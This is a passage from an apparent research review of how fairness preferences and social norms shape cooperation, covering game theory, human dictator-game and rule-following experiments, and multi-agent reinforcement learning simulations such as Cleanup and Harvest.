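In games like these, an agent needs information more than it needs an extra reward. A selfish driver who knows that everyone keeps right will keep right too. Here the norm selects an equilibrium. Vinitsky and colleagues distinguish this function from stabilizing cooperation in social dilemmas, where sanctions change the payoffs, but add that the two are often intertwined. In the public goods example, for instance, the players' inequity aversion makes cooperation an equilibrium, and the norm determines the level of cooperation.

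Agents need an internal reward for following a norm when the norm does not account for their private reasons to break it. Gintis gives the example of police officers who must report crimes but sometimes have a private reason not to, such as a bribe. A selfish officer files a report only if the official reward outweighs that reason. An officer who also values honesty for its own sake will report if the reward and the value placed on honesty together outweigh it. Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, goes further, arguing that theories of rational choice cannot fully explain why norms motivate people if they treat norms only as devices for selecting equilibria.

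Gintis's account also requires people to share basic beliefs about their social situation. Otherwise they may respond to the signal differently. Artificial agents from different developers could easily lack such shared beliefs.

### Agents with different standards of fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when developers train agents separately and each chooses a reasonable but different standard of fairness. Its simplest game has two equilibria, with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), and both players get 0 if they fail to coordinate. The first equilibrium has the higher total, 5 compared with 4. The second gives equal payoffs and is better for the worse-off player. A fair coin toss between them gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximizes their product, another well-known standard. All three solutions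 are impartial in that they do not depend on which player is which.

Impartial people can disagree about whether the equilibrium (4, 1) or (2, 2) is better because the payoffs are asymmetric. If the equilibria were (3, 2) and (2, 3), a fair coin toss between them would be the right choice by every impartial standard.

Two of the standards in the experiments closely match outcome-based preferences. The first is the total payoff, which an SVO agent at 45° maximizes in a two-player game. The second is the total minus β times the gap between the players, a form of inequity aversion. In a single round, the unequal outcome scores 5 − 3β under the second standard and the equal one scores 4, so the standard favors equality when β is above 1/3. Two agents using different standards can therefore fail to coordinate even though each cares about the other's payoff.

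The researchers used two kinds of learning agent. One learned a cooperative policy that maximized a chosen standard, along with a policy for punishing a partner that departed from it. The other had no explicit standard and instead considered how its behavior would affect its partner's learning. Each kind played four games, and the researchers compared agents trained together with agents trained separately. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar game about collecting coins, separately trained agents typically still cooperated. In the two games with competing standards, performance fell slightly when separately trained agents had the same standard and sharply when they had different ones.

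The more complex of these two games takes place on a grid. Players can take a cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Each coin of a second type is available to only one of the players. Always taking the cooperation coins gives the highest total, while fairness would sometimes let the player who benefits less take a coin of its own. The table gives the scores of the agents that had explicit standards. A score of 0 means that cooperation failed, and 1 is the best possible result under either standard:

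| One player's standard | Other player: total | Other player: total minus inequality | Other player: accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Total minus inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The players' roles differ, so it matters which player holds which standard. One mismatched pair scored 0.12, but 0.92 with the standards swapped. Conflict probably arose only when the player who benefited less wanted equality. That player took coins of its own, and its partner treated this as defection. Stastny and colleagues confirm that agents in this game sometimes punished behavior that merely followed another impartial standard.

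The proposed remedy was an agent that accepts more than one standard. Before punishing its partner, it checks whether the partner is following another standard on its list, and if so, it picks a standard from the list again. The pairing of an equality-minded agent with a total-maximizing agent had scored 0.12. The score rose to 0.69 when the equality-minded agent was flexible in this way, and to 0.91 when the total-maximizing agent was.

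However, a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn agent's standard. A developer that expects others to be flexible would have a reason to build an agent that never gives way, and two such agents would fail to coordinate. The experiments were also easier than real encounters would be, because the agents knew each other's rewards and the researchers wrote the short list of standards and the procedure for switching between them.

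The same kind of conflict can arise among language models. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a benchmark for how well these models cooperate, includes a proof that a small version of its game has two efficient equilibria that differ in which player gets a shared province. Each of the two players involved prefers the equilibrium that gives it the province.

### When preferences over outcomes can choose

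Outcome-based preferences do help when one equilibrium is better for everyone, as in the Stag Hunt. Two players each decide whether to hunt a stag, which requires both of them, or to gather food alone. Suppose hunting together gives each player 2, gathering always gives 1, and hunting alone gives −2 because the stag injures the hunter. There are two equilibria, one where both hunt and one where both gather. Hunting together is better for both, but a selfish player should hunt only if it is at least 75% sure that the other will.

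An SVO player at 45° counts the other player's injury as well as its own. If it gathers while the other hunts, the combined payoff is −1, the same as if it hunts alone. It therefore needs to be only 37.5% sure that the other will hunt to choose hunting itself. Players who start with moderate doubts are more likely to end up hunting together as a result.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, prove that making either player care more about the other's payoff widens the range of starting beliefs from which the two reach the better equilibrium. They also prove that the players always reach it if at least one of them puts enough weight on the other's payoff. With the payoffs used here, though, that player would have to ignore its own payoff completely.

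Inequity aversion is less dependable in this game. When α and β are both 0.5, a player must be at least 64% sure that its partner will hunt before hunting is worthwhile, compared with 75% for a selfish player. If α rises to 2, the threshold rises to 78%, because a player who hunts alone is injured and also strongly dislikes ending up behind its partner. With these payoffs, inequity aversion makes hunting more likely only if α is less than three times β.

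Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested learning agents. In the simple two-player game, making one agent weigh both payoffs equally was almost as effective as changing both agents. In a group of five, changing one agent made a large difference if the others interacted only with that agent, but had little effect if all five interacted with one another.

Agents had less success in a game in which five players each choose an effort level from 0 to 5 and each player's return depends on the lowest effort in the group. Any level that all five choose is an equilibrium, much as in the public goods game with inequity-averse players. The agents still coordinated poorly on the best level even when all five cared about the others and the returns to effort were high. Evidently, a player who cares about the others still cannot predict what the least committed member of the group will do.

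The benefit also depended on what the agents discovered while learning. In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, one caring agent helped little, because the stag chased whichever player was closer and usually injured that player before the two learned to meet it together. In another grid game, where plants were worth more to both players if left to ripen, one patient agent made it easy for the other to learn to wait. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a caring agent does worse than a selfish one if its partner never learns to cooperate.

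SVO can also determine how much an agent contributes in the public goods game. An agent with an SVO angle above the threshold of about 56° contributes everything it has, regardless of what the others give, so it doesn't need a norm to set its contribution.

### Where a norm comes from

Theory has no single explanation of how groups get the norms that can solve these problems. Lewis thought that people first settle on a convention by agreement, by chance or because one option stands out, and that precedent then reinforces it. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would try to meet a friend in New York if they could not communicate. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station, although nothing in the payoffs favored it.

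The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that players have no reason to choose an option just because it stands out, unless the others will choose it too. Learning models avoid this objection because their players respond to what others have done, so early accidents can decide which convention the players adopt. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, for example, amplify whatever patterns of joint behavior first arise by chance.

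But Sugden points out that any history is compatible with many rules, so players can coordinate by precedent only if they extend it to new cases in the same way. Suppose a group has always divided its apples equally among the agents present at the harvest, and then an agent arrives late. One member might infer from past divisions that the rule is equal shares for everyone, and another that it is equal shares for those who picked the apples.

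A concern for fair outcomes may be one way that groups choose among conventions. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* summarizes a theory by the economist Ken Binmore in which fairness norms exist to select among arrangements that are already stable and efficient. According to Binmore, people judge what is fair by implicitly working out what they would agree to if their identities were to be randomly reassigned after the bargain. An agent that joins an established group has a simpler task, since it only has to learn the convention that the others already follow.

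## Experiments with people: fair outcomes or accepted rules

People who give money to a stranger in a laboratory experiment may care about how the money is divided, or they may be doing what they think someone in their position should do. Economists have two main ways of separating these motives. They can keep the possible payoffs fixed and change what counts as appropriate, which should make no difference to someone who cares only about payoffs. They can also ask people to follow a rule that costs them money but doesn't affect anyone else's payoff, so that concern for others gives them no reason to comply.

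### Giving when taking is also possible

Most people who divide the money in a dictator game give the other person something, and economists often took this as evidence that people care about others' payoffs. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) tested that interpretation with 167 University of Maryland students in the role of dictator.

Both players started with $5, and the dictator got another $5 to keep or share. Of the 24 dictators who played this standard version, 71% gave something. List gave other dictators the added option of taking $1 from the other player, and only 35% of them gave anything. When dictators could take up to $5, only 10% gave, and the average dictator took $2.48. The economist Nicholas Bardsley had already found a similar effect in an experiment where dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two.

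Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion does not predict this. Under the formula, a dictator whose β is above 0.5 gives $2.50, which makes the payoffs equal, and a dictator with a lower β gives nothing. The option to take money should tempt only dictators with a low β, who would have given nothing without it. The share of givers should therefore have stayed about the same, but it fell by half when List added that one option.

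List also ran a version in which both players first earned their money by working for half an hour on mail for a charity fund-raiser. Dictators could again take up to $5, but only 28% took anything, and 66% neither gave nor took any money. The possible payoffs were the same as before, so the difference must come from how the players got their money. A reward based only on payoffs doesn't take that into account.

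List argues that dictators use the available options to work out what others expect of them. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice in the standard version, but it looks more restrained when the dictator could have taken $5. List acknowledges, however, that the experiment cannot identify the mechanism. Dictators might want to avoid looking selfish, to themselves or to the experimenter, and having more options gives them more ways to do that. The results don't rule out concern for others either, since some dictators in every version passed up the most selfish option.

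### The same payoffs, judged differently

Adding an option to take changes both the possible payoffs and what giving nothing seems to mean. Krupka and Weber kept the possible payoffs the same across two games. In the standard game, the dictator starts with $10 and the other person with nothing. In the "bully" game, each starts with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. The dictator can choose any whole-dollar split of $10 in either game, but ending up with $8 means giving $2 in the standard game and taking $3 in the bully game.

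The researchers had 199 people who never played the games rate how appropriate each action was, with a bonus for matching the most common rating in their session. Another 106 people then made real choices as dictators. From those choices, Krupka and Weber estimated that people would give up $5.66 to take a very appropriate action (rated +1) instead of a very inappropriate one (rated −1), or about $2.83 per point. The table uses that estimate to work out what several options are worth to an average dictator, counting both money and appropriateness:

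| Dictator ends up with | Rating, standard game | Rating, bully game | Worth, standard game | Worth, bully game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −0.80 | −0.90 | $7.73 | $7.45 |
| $8 | −0.44 | −0.67 | $6.75 | $6.10 |
| $6 | 0.14 | −0.09 | $6.40 | $5.75 |
| $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 | $7.46 | $7.63 |

Keeping everything is the best option in the standard game by 27 cents, and an equal split is the best option in the bully game by 18 cents. People differ and their choices are noisy, so a gap this small would change how many people choose each option, but not everyone would choose differently. The in-between options lose the most value in the bully game. Raters judged taking $1 much less harshly than taking $5, but the better rating does not make up for the $4 the dictator gives up.

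The dictators behaved accordingly. Excluding nine people who gave away more than half, 17% chose an equal split in the standard game, compared with 37% in the bully game. The share who left the other person between $1 and $4 fell from 46% to 28%. Among those who left the other person less than half, the share who left nothing rose from 40% to 52%.

Inequity aversion predicts the same choices in both games. Its standard form also predicts that nobody will choose anything between keeping everything and splitting equally, although a formula in which larger gaps hurt disproportionately more could allow such choices. Neither theory explains the nine people who gave away more than half. They ended up with less money than the other person, and the raters considered their choices less appropriate than an equal split.

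The ratings also fit some earlier experiments. In one by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, dictators could take $10 and leave without playing, and the other person would never learn about the game. With this option, average sharing fell by about half. Krupka and Weber's raters rated leaving quietly at −0.07 and staying and keeping the $10 at −0.82, although the payoffs are the same. For List's games, the rating for giving nothing rose from −0.75 to −0.26 when the dictator could have taken $1, which supports List's interpretation.

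### Following a rule that helps nobody

A dictator's choice always affects another person, so concern for payoffs could be part of the motive. In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) measured rule-following in a task that affected nobody else. Each participant guided an on-screen stick figure past five red traffic lights, each of which turned green five seconds after the figure reached it. The instructions stated that the rule was to wait for green, but participants could move the figure on at any time. They started with €8 and lost 8 cents for each second they took, so waiting at all five lights cost €2.

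Participants faced no penalty for breaking the rule, yet 62.5% of the 552 who got this instruction waited at every light. When the researchers explained that the lights would change after five seconds, without calling it a rule, only 12.5% waited that long in total. The familiar look of traffic lights therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

The participants then played one of several games that economists use to study social behavior. In the public goods game, groups of four played ten rounds, and each token a player contributed gave every member of the group half a token. In the trust game, one player sends money, which is tripled before it reaches a second player, who decides how much to send back. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer.

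| Game | Participants | How waiting at the lights related to behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, similar people grouped together | 72 | By the last round, rule-followers contributed 64% and rule-breakers 29% |
| Public goods, people grouped at random | 112 | No relationship with individual contributions |
| Trust | 96 | No difference in sending; rule-followers returned more, on borderline evidence |
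| Dictator | 134 | Weak positive correlation with giving (0.19) |
| Ultimatum | 138 | No significant correlation with offers or with the lowest offer accepted |

The public goods results are the most informative. The researchers secretly grouped people by how long they had waited at the lights. Both types of group began by contributing about 58% of their tokens. Groups of rule-followers, who had waited longer, stayed near that level, while contributions in the other groups declined. In randomly formed groups, contributions fell from about 60% to just over 40%, and people who had waited at the lights contributed no more than the rest.

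Kimbrough and Vostroknutov suggest that the people who waited were following a rule of contributing as long as others do, which cannot sustain cooperation in a group where many members ignore it. If waiting were a sign of generosity, these people should have given more in any group. The researchers also asked other people to rate contributions, and the raters judged selfish contributions less harshly when the rest of the group had contributed little, which supports the idea of a conditional rule.

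Inequity-averse players would also reduce their contributions to match a low contributor, so the public goods game cannot separate the two motives by itself. The traffic lights separate them because waiting does not make anyone's payoff fairer. However, the link between waiting at the lights and behavior in the other games is fairly weak. In the ultimatum game, a difference appears only at the extremes, where the tenth of responders who waited longest would accept no less than €5 of €16 on average, compared with €2 for the tenth who waited least. Each of these groups had only seven people.

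Traffic lights may mean different things in different places. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018), in *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms*, replaced them with a choice between two actions, one of which cost money but was "the rule". People in five countries behaved similarly. In early data from this simpler task, the correlation between compliance and giving in the dictator game was 0.41, about twice that in the traffic-light task.

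*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports the largest study of this kind, with 14,034 participants, most of them recruited online. The basic task had a single traffic light, and waiting for it cost participants about half of what they could have earned. Between 55% and 70% waited. Compliance fell from 70% to 58% when participants first had to answer questions about how they would be paid, which made the gain from breaking the rule more obvious. About 60% followed the rule in a version with no traffic light.

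One objection is that these participants were just obeying the experimenter. Gächter and colleagues accept this description and argue that any rule is a demand for certain behavior. But obeying an instruction differs from following a norm that developed within a group, and the task measures obedience more directly. Waiting did have some shared approval, since nearly 80% of people who judged the task from outside thought that others would consider it very appropriate.

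### What others do and what others approve

People's expectations about what others do and what others approve of usually agree, so it is hard to tell which one matters. In *Do the Right Thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) shifted the expectations of dictators in a dictator game toward either fairness or selfishness and looked at cases in which the two kinds of expectation conflicted. Dictators' expectations about what other dictators would do predicted their own choices, but their beliefs about what others thought one should do had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for expected behavior.

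This is a problem for Krupka and Weber's formula, which has a term for approval but none for what others do. Bicchieri and Sontuoso's later formula fits the result better, because in it a norm stops mattering when the player no longer expects others to follow it.

Gächter and colleagues found that both kinds of expectation mattered. They asked some participants whether they would wait at the light if various proportions of people disapproved of breaking the rule. The share who said they would wait rose from 35% when at most a fifth disapproved to 56% when at least four-fifths did. They asked other participants the same question but varied how many people followed the rule, and the share rose from 29% to 56%. In each group, about one person in five would wait in every case, and around a third would never wait.

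These findings can be reconciled if participants who learned that most people disapproved of breaking the rule inferred that most people followed it. Approval would then have worked partly by changing what participants expected others to do. Behavior can also affect disapproval, as in a further experiment by Gächter and colleagues, where people who had watched others break the rule judged violations less harshly. An agent that learns from both conduct and disapproval should therefore not treat them as independent evidence.

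Bad examples had a limited effect on behavior. When participants watched six others break the rule, 55% still followed it, compared with 77% of those who saw nobody else.

### Evidence for stable preferences over payoffs

People do have preferences over payoffs. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk gave students in Zurich a long series of choices between two ways of dividing money and repeated the exercise about three months later. Their 2019 paper, *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, sorted participants into types without defining the types in advance. About 40% put a substantial weight on the other person's payoff, even when that person was ahead. About half put a smaller positive weight on it. The rest, roughly a tenth, disliked being behind and otherwise acted selfishly. Participants mostly stayed in the same type over time, and the types helped predict how they behaved in separate trust games.

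These results fit social value orientation better than inequity aversion. Participants did care more about the other person's payoff when they were ahead, as inequity aversion would suggest. But when they were behind, most still gave that payoff positive weight and were willing to help the other person. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula the weight turns negative in that case, so such help lowers the giver's utility.

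Choices of this kind are harder to explain by norms. People have customs about splitting a windfall, but probably none about whether to give up 70 cents so that a stranger can gain $1.10. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov acknowledge evidence that people give more when giving costs them less, as one would expect if they were weighing their own payoff against someone else's. A broad norm such as "help when it costs you little" could produce the same pattern, but that norm is so close to a weight on others' payoffs that it adds little to the explanation.

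A recent review by Fehr and Charness, *Social Preferences*, concludes that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference rather than being purely selfish. The experiments on rule-following are compatible with this, and mainly show that a stable preference over payoffs cannot be the whole explanation, since people respond to differences that leave every payoff the same.

Gächter and colleagues tested how much concern for others adds to rule-following. In one version of their task, breaking the rule canceled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. With the donation at stake, compliance rose from 55% to 61%, a modest increase compared with the share who already complied without it. The share who would follow the rule whatever others did or thought rose more, from about 27% to 39%. People seem to rely less on one another's example when breaking a rule does harm. But the effect of a small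 charity donation is weak evidence of how strongly people care about the payoffs of members of their own group.

### Whether norms can explain any choice

Explanations based on norms can be too easy to give, because researchers can infer a norm of sharing when people share and a norm that allows keeping the money when they keep it. Fehr and Schmidt's formula is easier to refute because it has a fixed standard of fairness. Once researchers have estimated α and β, they can also use the formula to predict behavior in new games without finding out what the players consider appropriate.

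Krupka and Weber respond by measuring norms separately from behavior. Their raters had no stake in the dictators' choices, and the ratings led to specific predictions that could have been wrong. For example, it was not obvious in advance that the bully game would produce more equal splits and that, among people who did not split equally, a larger share would take everything. The weights estimated from their own experiment also predicted the main patterns in List's games and in the experiment where dictators could leave quietly.

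The raters were probably not just guessing what dictators would do, since 83% of them called an equal split in the standard game very appropriate, but only 17% of dictators chose one. The ratings don't seem to depend on self-interest either. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and uninvolved people, and found them stable across the three roles.

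Researchers can also check the method on norms they already know about. Krupka, Weber and colleagues did this in *When in Rome* (2022) with tipping and punctuality, which vary between countries. Participants in the United States tried to match the ratings given by either someone at their own university or someone born in a particular country. Krupka and Weber also describe an earlier version of this work, in which foreign-born students gave different ratings when matching American students than when matching people from home, in line with known differences between the countries.

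Measured norms can also fail to predict behavior. When Kimbrough and Vostroknutov collected ratings for the trust game, participants rated returning everything as the most appropriate response, yet hardly anyone returned more than half. Krupka and Weber's weights predicted more fairness than people showed in games with smaller stakes. These failures count against particular versions of the theory, but they show that the theory can be tested.

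The criticism applies more strongly to the rule-following experiments. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov measured the norms for their games only after seeing how people had played. Until they had those ratings, almost any result could have fitted some plausible norm. A difference between rule-followers and rule-breakers would show that a norm was affecting play, while finding no difference could mean that players were acting strategically, as Kimbrough and Vostroknutov suggest for offers in the ultimatum game. They acknowledge this weakness and say that no theory can yet identify the norm in a new situation in advance.

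### Using laboratory results to design agents

Most of these experiments study people's motives and provide little evidence about which motive would help a group of agents cooperate. The sum of money in a dictator game is fixed, so no choice increases the players' total payoff. In the public goods game, which is much closer to Cleanup, a disposition to follow rules sustained cooperation when everyone in the group had it, but made no visible difference when only some people did. A designer who controls every agent can give them all this disposition, but cannot count on outsiders having it.

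Laboratory data can help measure what people will accept. Before deploying an agent, a designer could describe its possible actions to the people it will deal with, ask them to rate how acceptable each action is, and pay them for matching one another's ratings. These ratings would capture distinctions that an outcome-based reward misses, such as the difference between failing to give and taking. They would apply only to the population that supplied them. Most participants in the studies described here were students in the United States and Western Europe or online workers in the United States.

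It is harder to decide how much weight the ratings should have in an agent's reward. In Krupka and Weber's own games, with $10 at stake, people would pay an estimated $5.66 to move from a very inappropriate action to a very appropriate one. In List's games, where the dictator had $5 to share, the estimate was $2.67. Both are a little over half the amount at stake. If people's concern for norms grows with the stakes, a fixed penalty would be too strong to match their behavior at low stakes and too weak at high ones. Two estimates are not enough to establish that it does, and Krupka and Weber expect that much higher stakes would require different weights.

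Human compliance probably also has several sources that a single reward term would not reproduce. In *Why do people follow social norms?*, Gross and Vostroknutov review reasons people follow norms even in private. People may have internalized the norm, want to think well of themselves, or be guided by what others do and believe. Someone who waits at a red light on an otherwise empty screen may have any of these reasons, and how they respond to a change in circumstances would depend on which one it is. A designer who adds a penalty for violations has to choose which of these responses the agent should have.

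## Simulations of agents with inequity aversion or social value orientation

In laboratory experiments with people, researchers have to work out which of several motives explains a choice, whereas a simulated agent has only the motives its designer gives it. Researchers can therefore train one group of agents with a preference over payoffs and another without it. If only the first group cooperates, the preference is probably responsible. Most of these experiments use the games Cleanup, where agents have to clear waste before apples will grow, and Harvest, where apples grow back only if agents leave some unpicked.

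### A running total of rewards

Because agents in these games eat apples at different moments, Hughes and colleagues did not apply Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the rewards at each step. They gave each agent a running total that fades over time:

eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here rⱼ(t) is agent j's reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ helps set how fast old rewards fade. The inequity-averse agent compares these totals instead of payoffs, and it loses utility at every step while a gap remains.

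The repeated penalty makes the weights stronger than they look. The best results came from an α of 5 (the weight on being behind) and a β of 0.05 (the weight on being ahead). If the totals fade by 2.5% per step and an agent eats one apple while the others eat nothing, its lead starts at 1 point and adds up to 40 over all steps. With a β of 0.05, the apple brings 1 point of reward but 2 points of penalties, ignoring the discount on later rewards. A β of 0.05 would then act like a β of 2 in a one-off game, where Fehr and Schmidt considered even a β of 1 implausible for people.

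### Guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents and tested aversion to being ahead separately from aversion to being behind. They describe the first as a simple model of guilt and the second as a simple model of envy.

Giving all five agents guilt solved Cleanup. Two of them consistently cleared large amounts of waste, and the group earned a large collective return. An agent that is ahead can close the gap fastest by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for the others to eat. Envy didn't help, because an envious agent can fine the agents in the apple field, but a fine for eating does not make cleaning more attractive.

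In Harvest, five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones. Who is ahead depends on the arrangement of the apples, which changes quickly, so guilt is a poor guide to whether an agent is picking too many. Envy worked much better, even with only one envious agent in a group of five. That agent fined others that picked too fast, and they learned to pick more slowly.

Each fine reduces the combined reward of the two agents involved by as much as 51 apples would add. Groups with an envious agent ate many more apples than selfish groups, but they lost much of that gain to fines.

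Guilt avoids this waste, but it works only if most of the group feels it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable". A guilty agent gives up apples when it gets ahead, and a selfish co-player can eat them without ever cleaning. A designer who controls only one agent in a group could therefore make some use of envy but very little of guilt, though the other members might not want an envious agent to fine them for doing well.

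### Why the timing of the reward matters

Inequity aversion makes long-term harm easier to learn about because the penalty comes at about the same time as the selfish act. When Hughes and colleagues tested this by delaying the intrinsic reward, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup and envy no longer helped in Harvest.

Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from faster learning about long-term consequences. The test cannot show how large that part is, because delaying any reward makes it harder to learn from, even if the reward works only by changing which actions are worth taking.

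The paper also includes a short argument about incentives. Over a short period, let a cooperator earn c and a defector earn a larger amount d. If a share s of the group cooperates, a defector is s(d − c) ahead of the group's average. Guilt with a total weight of B then lowers the defector's utility to

d − B · s · (d − c)

Cooperating is better in the short run if B times s is above 1. With a B of 2, as in the apple example, more than half the group must already be cooperating, so guilt can keep cooperation going but does not easily start it.

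According to Hughes and colleagues, this explains why the two games need different aversions. In Cleanup, several agents happen to cooperate early in training, so guilty agents can preserve that cooperation. In Harvest, agents first learn to pick everything, so an envious agent has others to punish. On this account, an agent's preference matters less than one might expect, because its effect depends on what the group happens to do first.

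The researchers also put their agents into simple versions of the dictator game. Guilty agents pressed a button that sent their uneaten apples to the other player, although they could only lose by doing so. Envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer player's apples, although they gained nothing. Hughes and colleagues compare this to people's giving in the laboratory. List's experiments are a reason to treat that comparison with care, because giving fell sharply once dictators could also take from the other player. A simulation can show that a motive is enough to produce some behavior, but people may behave the same way for another reason.

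### Agents with unequal opportunities

Kim and Sycara (2025) had less success with inequity aversion in these games when they compared it with their own method in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*. Their four agents had fixed starting positions, so in Cleanup two began near the waste and two near the apples. The inequity-averse agents failed to learn to cooperate in Cleanup and did poorly in Harvest. This is not a close replication, because the learning algorithm was different and the formula in the paper compares rewards without a running total. Even so, the original result seems to depend on details of the setup.

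Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, trained ten agents in Harvest and gave half of them 0.5 points per apple and the other half 1.5. The low-reward agents therefore fall behind even if all the agents behave the same way. Under inequity aversion, the penalty for being behind was so large that the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the apples. Agents with a social value orientation (SVO) of 45° kept moving, but the low-reward ones aimed their beams at the high-reward ones. A hit here removes the target for 25 steps, which narrows the gap in rewards.

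Their remedy is to measure each agent's outcome against the range of outcomes possible for that agent. They illustrate it with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets five years and the cooperator three. Judged by prison time alone, the defector looks like the victim. On a scale from 0 for a prisoner's worst possible outcome to 1 for their best, the defector scores 1 and the cooperator 0.

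Demir and colleagues scaled each agent's running total between the lowest and highest values it had reached so far. They also let agents share information only with nearby agents, and gave some agents a stronger social preference than others. With these changes, agents cooperated more in Harvest and in a two-player game about collecting coins. But an agent that others had always kept away from the apples would never have reached a high total, so a small improvement could make it look well off.

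The scaling also involves a decision about fairness, because it treats unequal pay for the same work as acceptable. Some groups would disagree, and an agent with this reward cannot find out whether its own group does.

### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues used the target form of SVO, which penalizes an agent for missing its target angle, and the same kind of running total as Hughes and colleagues. Each population had 30 agents, and five played together in each episode, so each agent's group changed during training.

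The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest that divides the apples into separate patches. A patch never regrows once agents have eaten all its apples. For each game, the researchers trained 12 uniform populations, in which every agent had the same angle (0°, 45° or 90°), and 80 mixed populations, in which the angles varied around a mean between 15° and 75°.

The table gives average results once learning had settled. An equality score of 1 means that all agents earned the same, and 0 means that one agent earned everything:

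| Population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

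The populations at 90° earned a lot of reward but divided it unequally. Every agent in them wants the others to have all the reward, but they can't all get this because some agents have to eat the apples. Most agents specialized in helping and a few in eating. They kept these roles whoever they played with, so McKee and colleagues consider their policies less general than those from mixed populations.

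Because a few agents with high returns can raise the total, McKee and colleagues also compared the median agent's return. In HarvestPatch, it averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the averages were 14.4 and 4.2. The researchers conclude that diversity within a population helps.

The evidence for diversity itself is weaker than these averages suggest. The mixed populations did best at a mean of 75°, but no uniform population was tested at that angle. The only mean tested in both mixed and uniform populations was 45°, where mixing raised the return somewhat in HarvestPatch and left it close to zero in Cleanup. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles slightly raised the median return in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, and had no clear effect in Cleanup. Agents that are strongly but not entirely altruistic might do as well without the variety.

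The poor results at 45° in Cleanup are also puzzling, because McKee and colleagues liken these agents to the inequity-averse agents that succeeded there in 2018. The reason may be the weight on the social term, which the researchers chose by testing populations in which every agent was at 90° and then used for all the others. A weight that suits altruistic agents could easily be too small for agents rewarded for equality.

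The link between an agent's angle and its behavior is clearer. In one mixed population per game, agents with larger angles cleared more waste and were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch. They also developed habits that were not specified in the reward. In HarvestPatch they kept farther from one another, which reduced the harvesting pressure on each patch, and in Cleanup they went to clean while apples were still in view.

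### Combining altruism and fairness

SVO and inequity aversion seem to have complementary faults, which is a reason to combine them. Wei and colleagues did so in a paper that is dated 2022 but appeared online only in July 2026. Their formula has a weight for how selfish an agent is and a parameter for how averse it is to inequality. They also replaced the running total of past rewards with the rewards each agent later earned, so an agent gets credit for the apples its cleaning makes possible.

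They tested pairs of agents in a harder form of Cleanup in which cleaning failed half the time. Each method had ten training runs:

| Reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Collective return per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 | 310 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 140 |
| Common reward | 0 | 180 |
| Own reward only | 0 | 120 |

In every run with the common reward or with selfish agents, one agent cleaned and the other took a free ride. Selfish agents presumably clean because, in a group of two, the cleaner can still get a good share of the apples. This makes the dilemma milder than the five-player version. With normal cleaning, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs under the combined reward and in three under inequity aversion.

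In Cleanup, agents cleaned more in total when the reward made them less selfish. When it made them more averse to inequality, the amount of cleaning hardly changed, but they divided both the work and the apples more evenly. Extreme altruism brought back the unequal outcomes that McKee and colleagues had seen at 90°.

In Harvest, a pair of agents earned 720 points per episode with the combined reward, compared with 430 under inequity aversion, but each method was run only once. Altruism accounted for most of the gain. In groups of five, changing the fairness parameter made no difference until the researchers raised the concern for equality to an extreme level, and even then the group overused the apples.

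The best agents put 70% of the weight on the other agent's return and 30% on their own. Wei and colleagues also report that their agents tended not to punish free-riders. Such agents would probably be easy to exploit, but the experiments paired them only with agents that had the same reward.

### Estimating what others earn

The agents in these simulations could read one another's rewards, but the agents built by Mohamed and colleagues have to estimate them. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses the same method to estimate another agent's reward from what that agent sees and does. For example, an agent that has learned that eating an apple earns 1 point will estimate that another agent eating an apple also earns 1 point.

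The agents then feed these estimates into a standard preference. The researchers tested inequity aversion, the weighted-sum form of SVO, and simple benevolence, under which an agent gains when the others' average reward rises. For each preference, they compared the results with those of agents that could see the true rewards.

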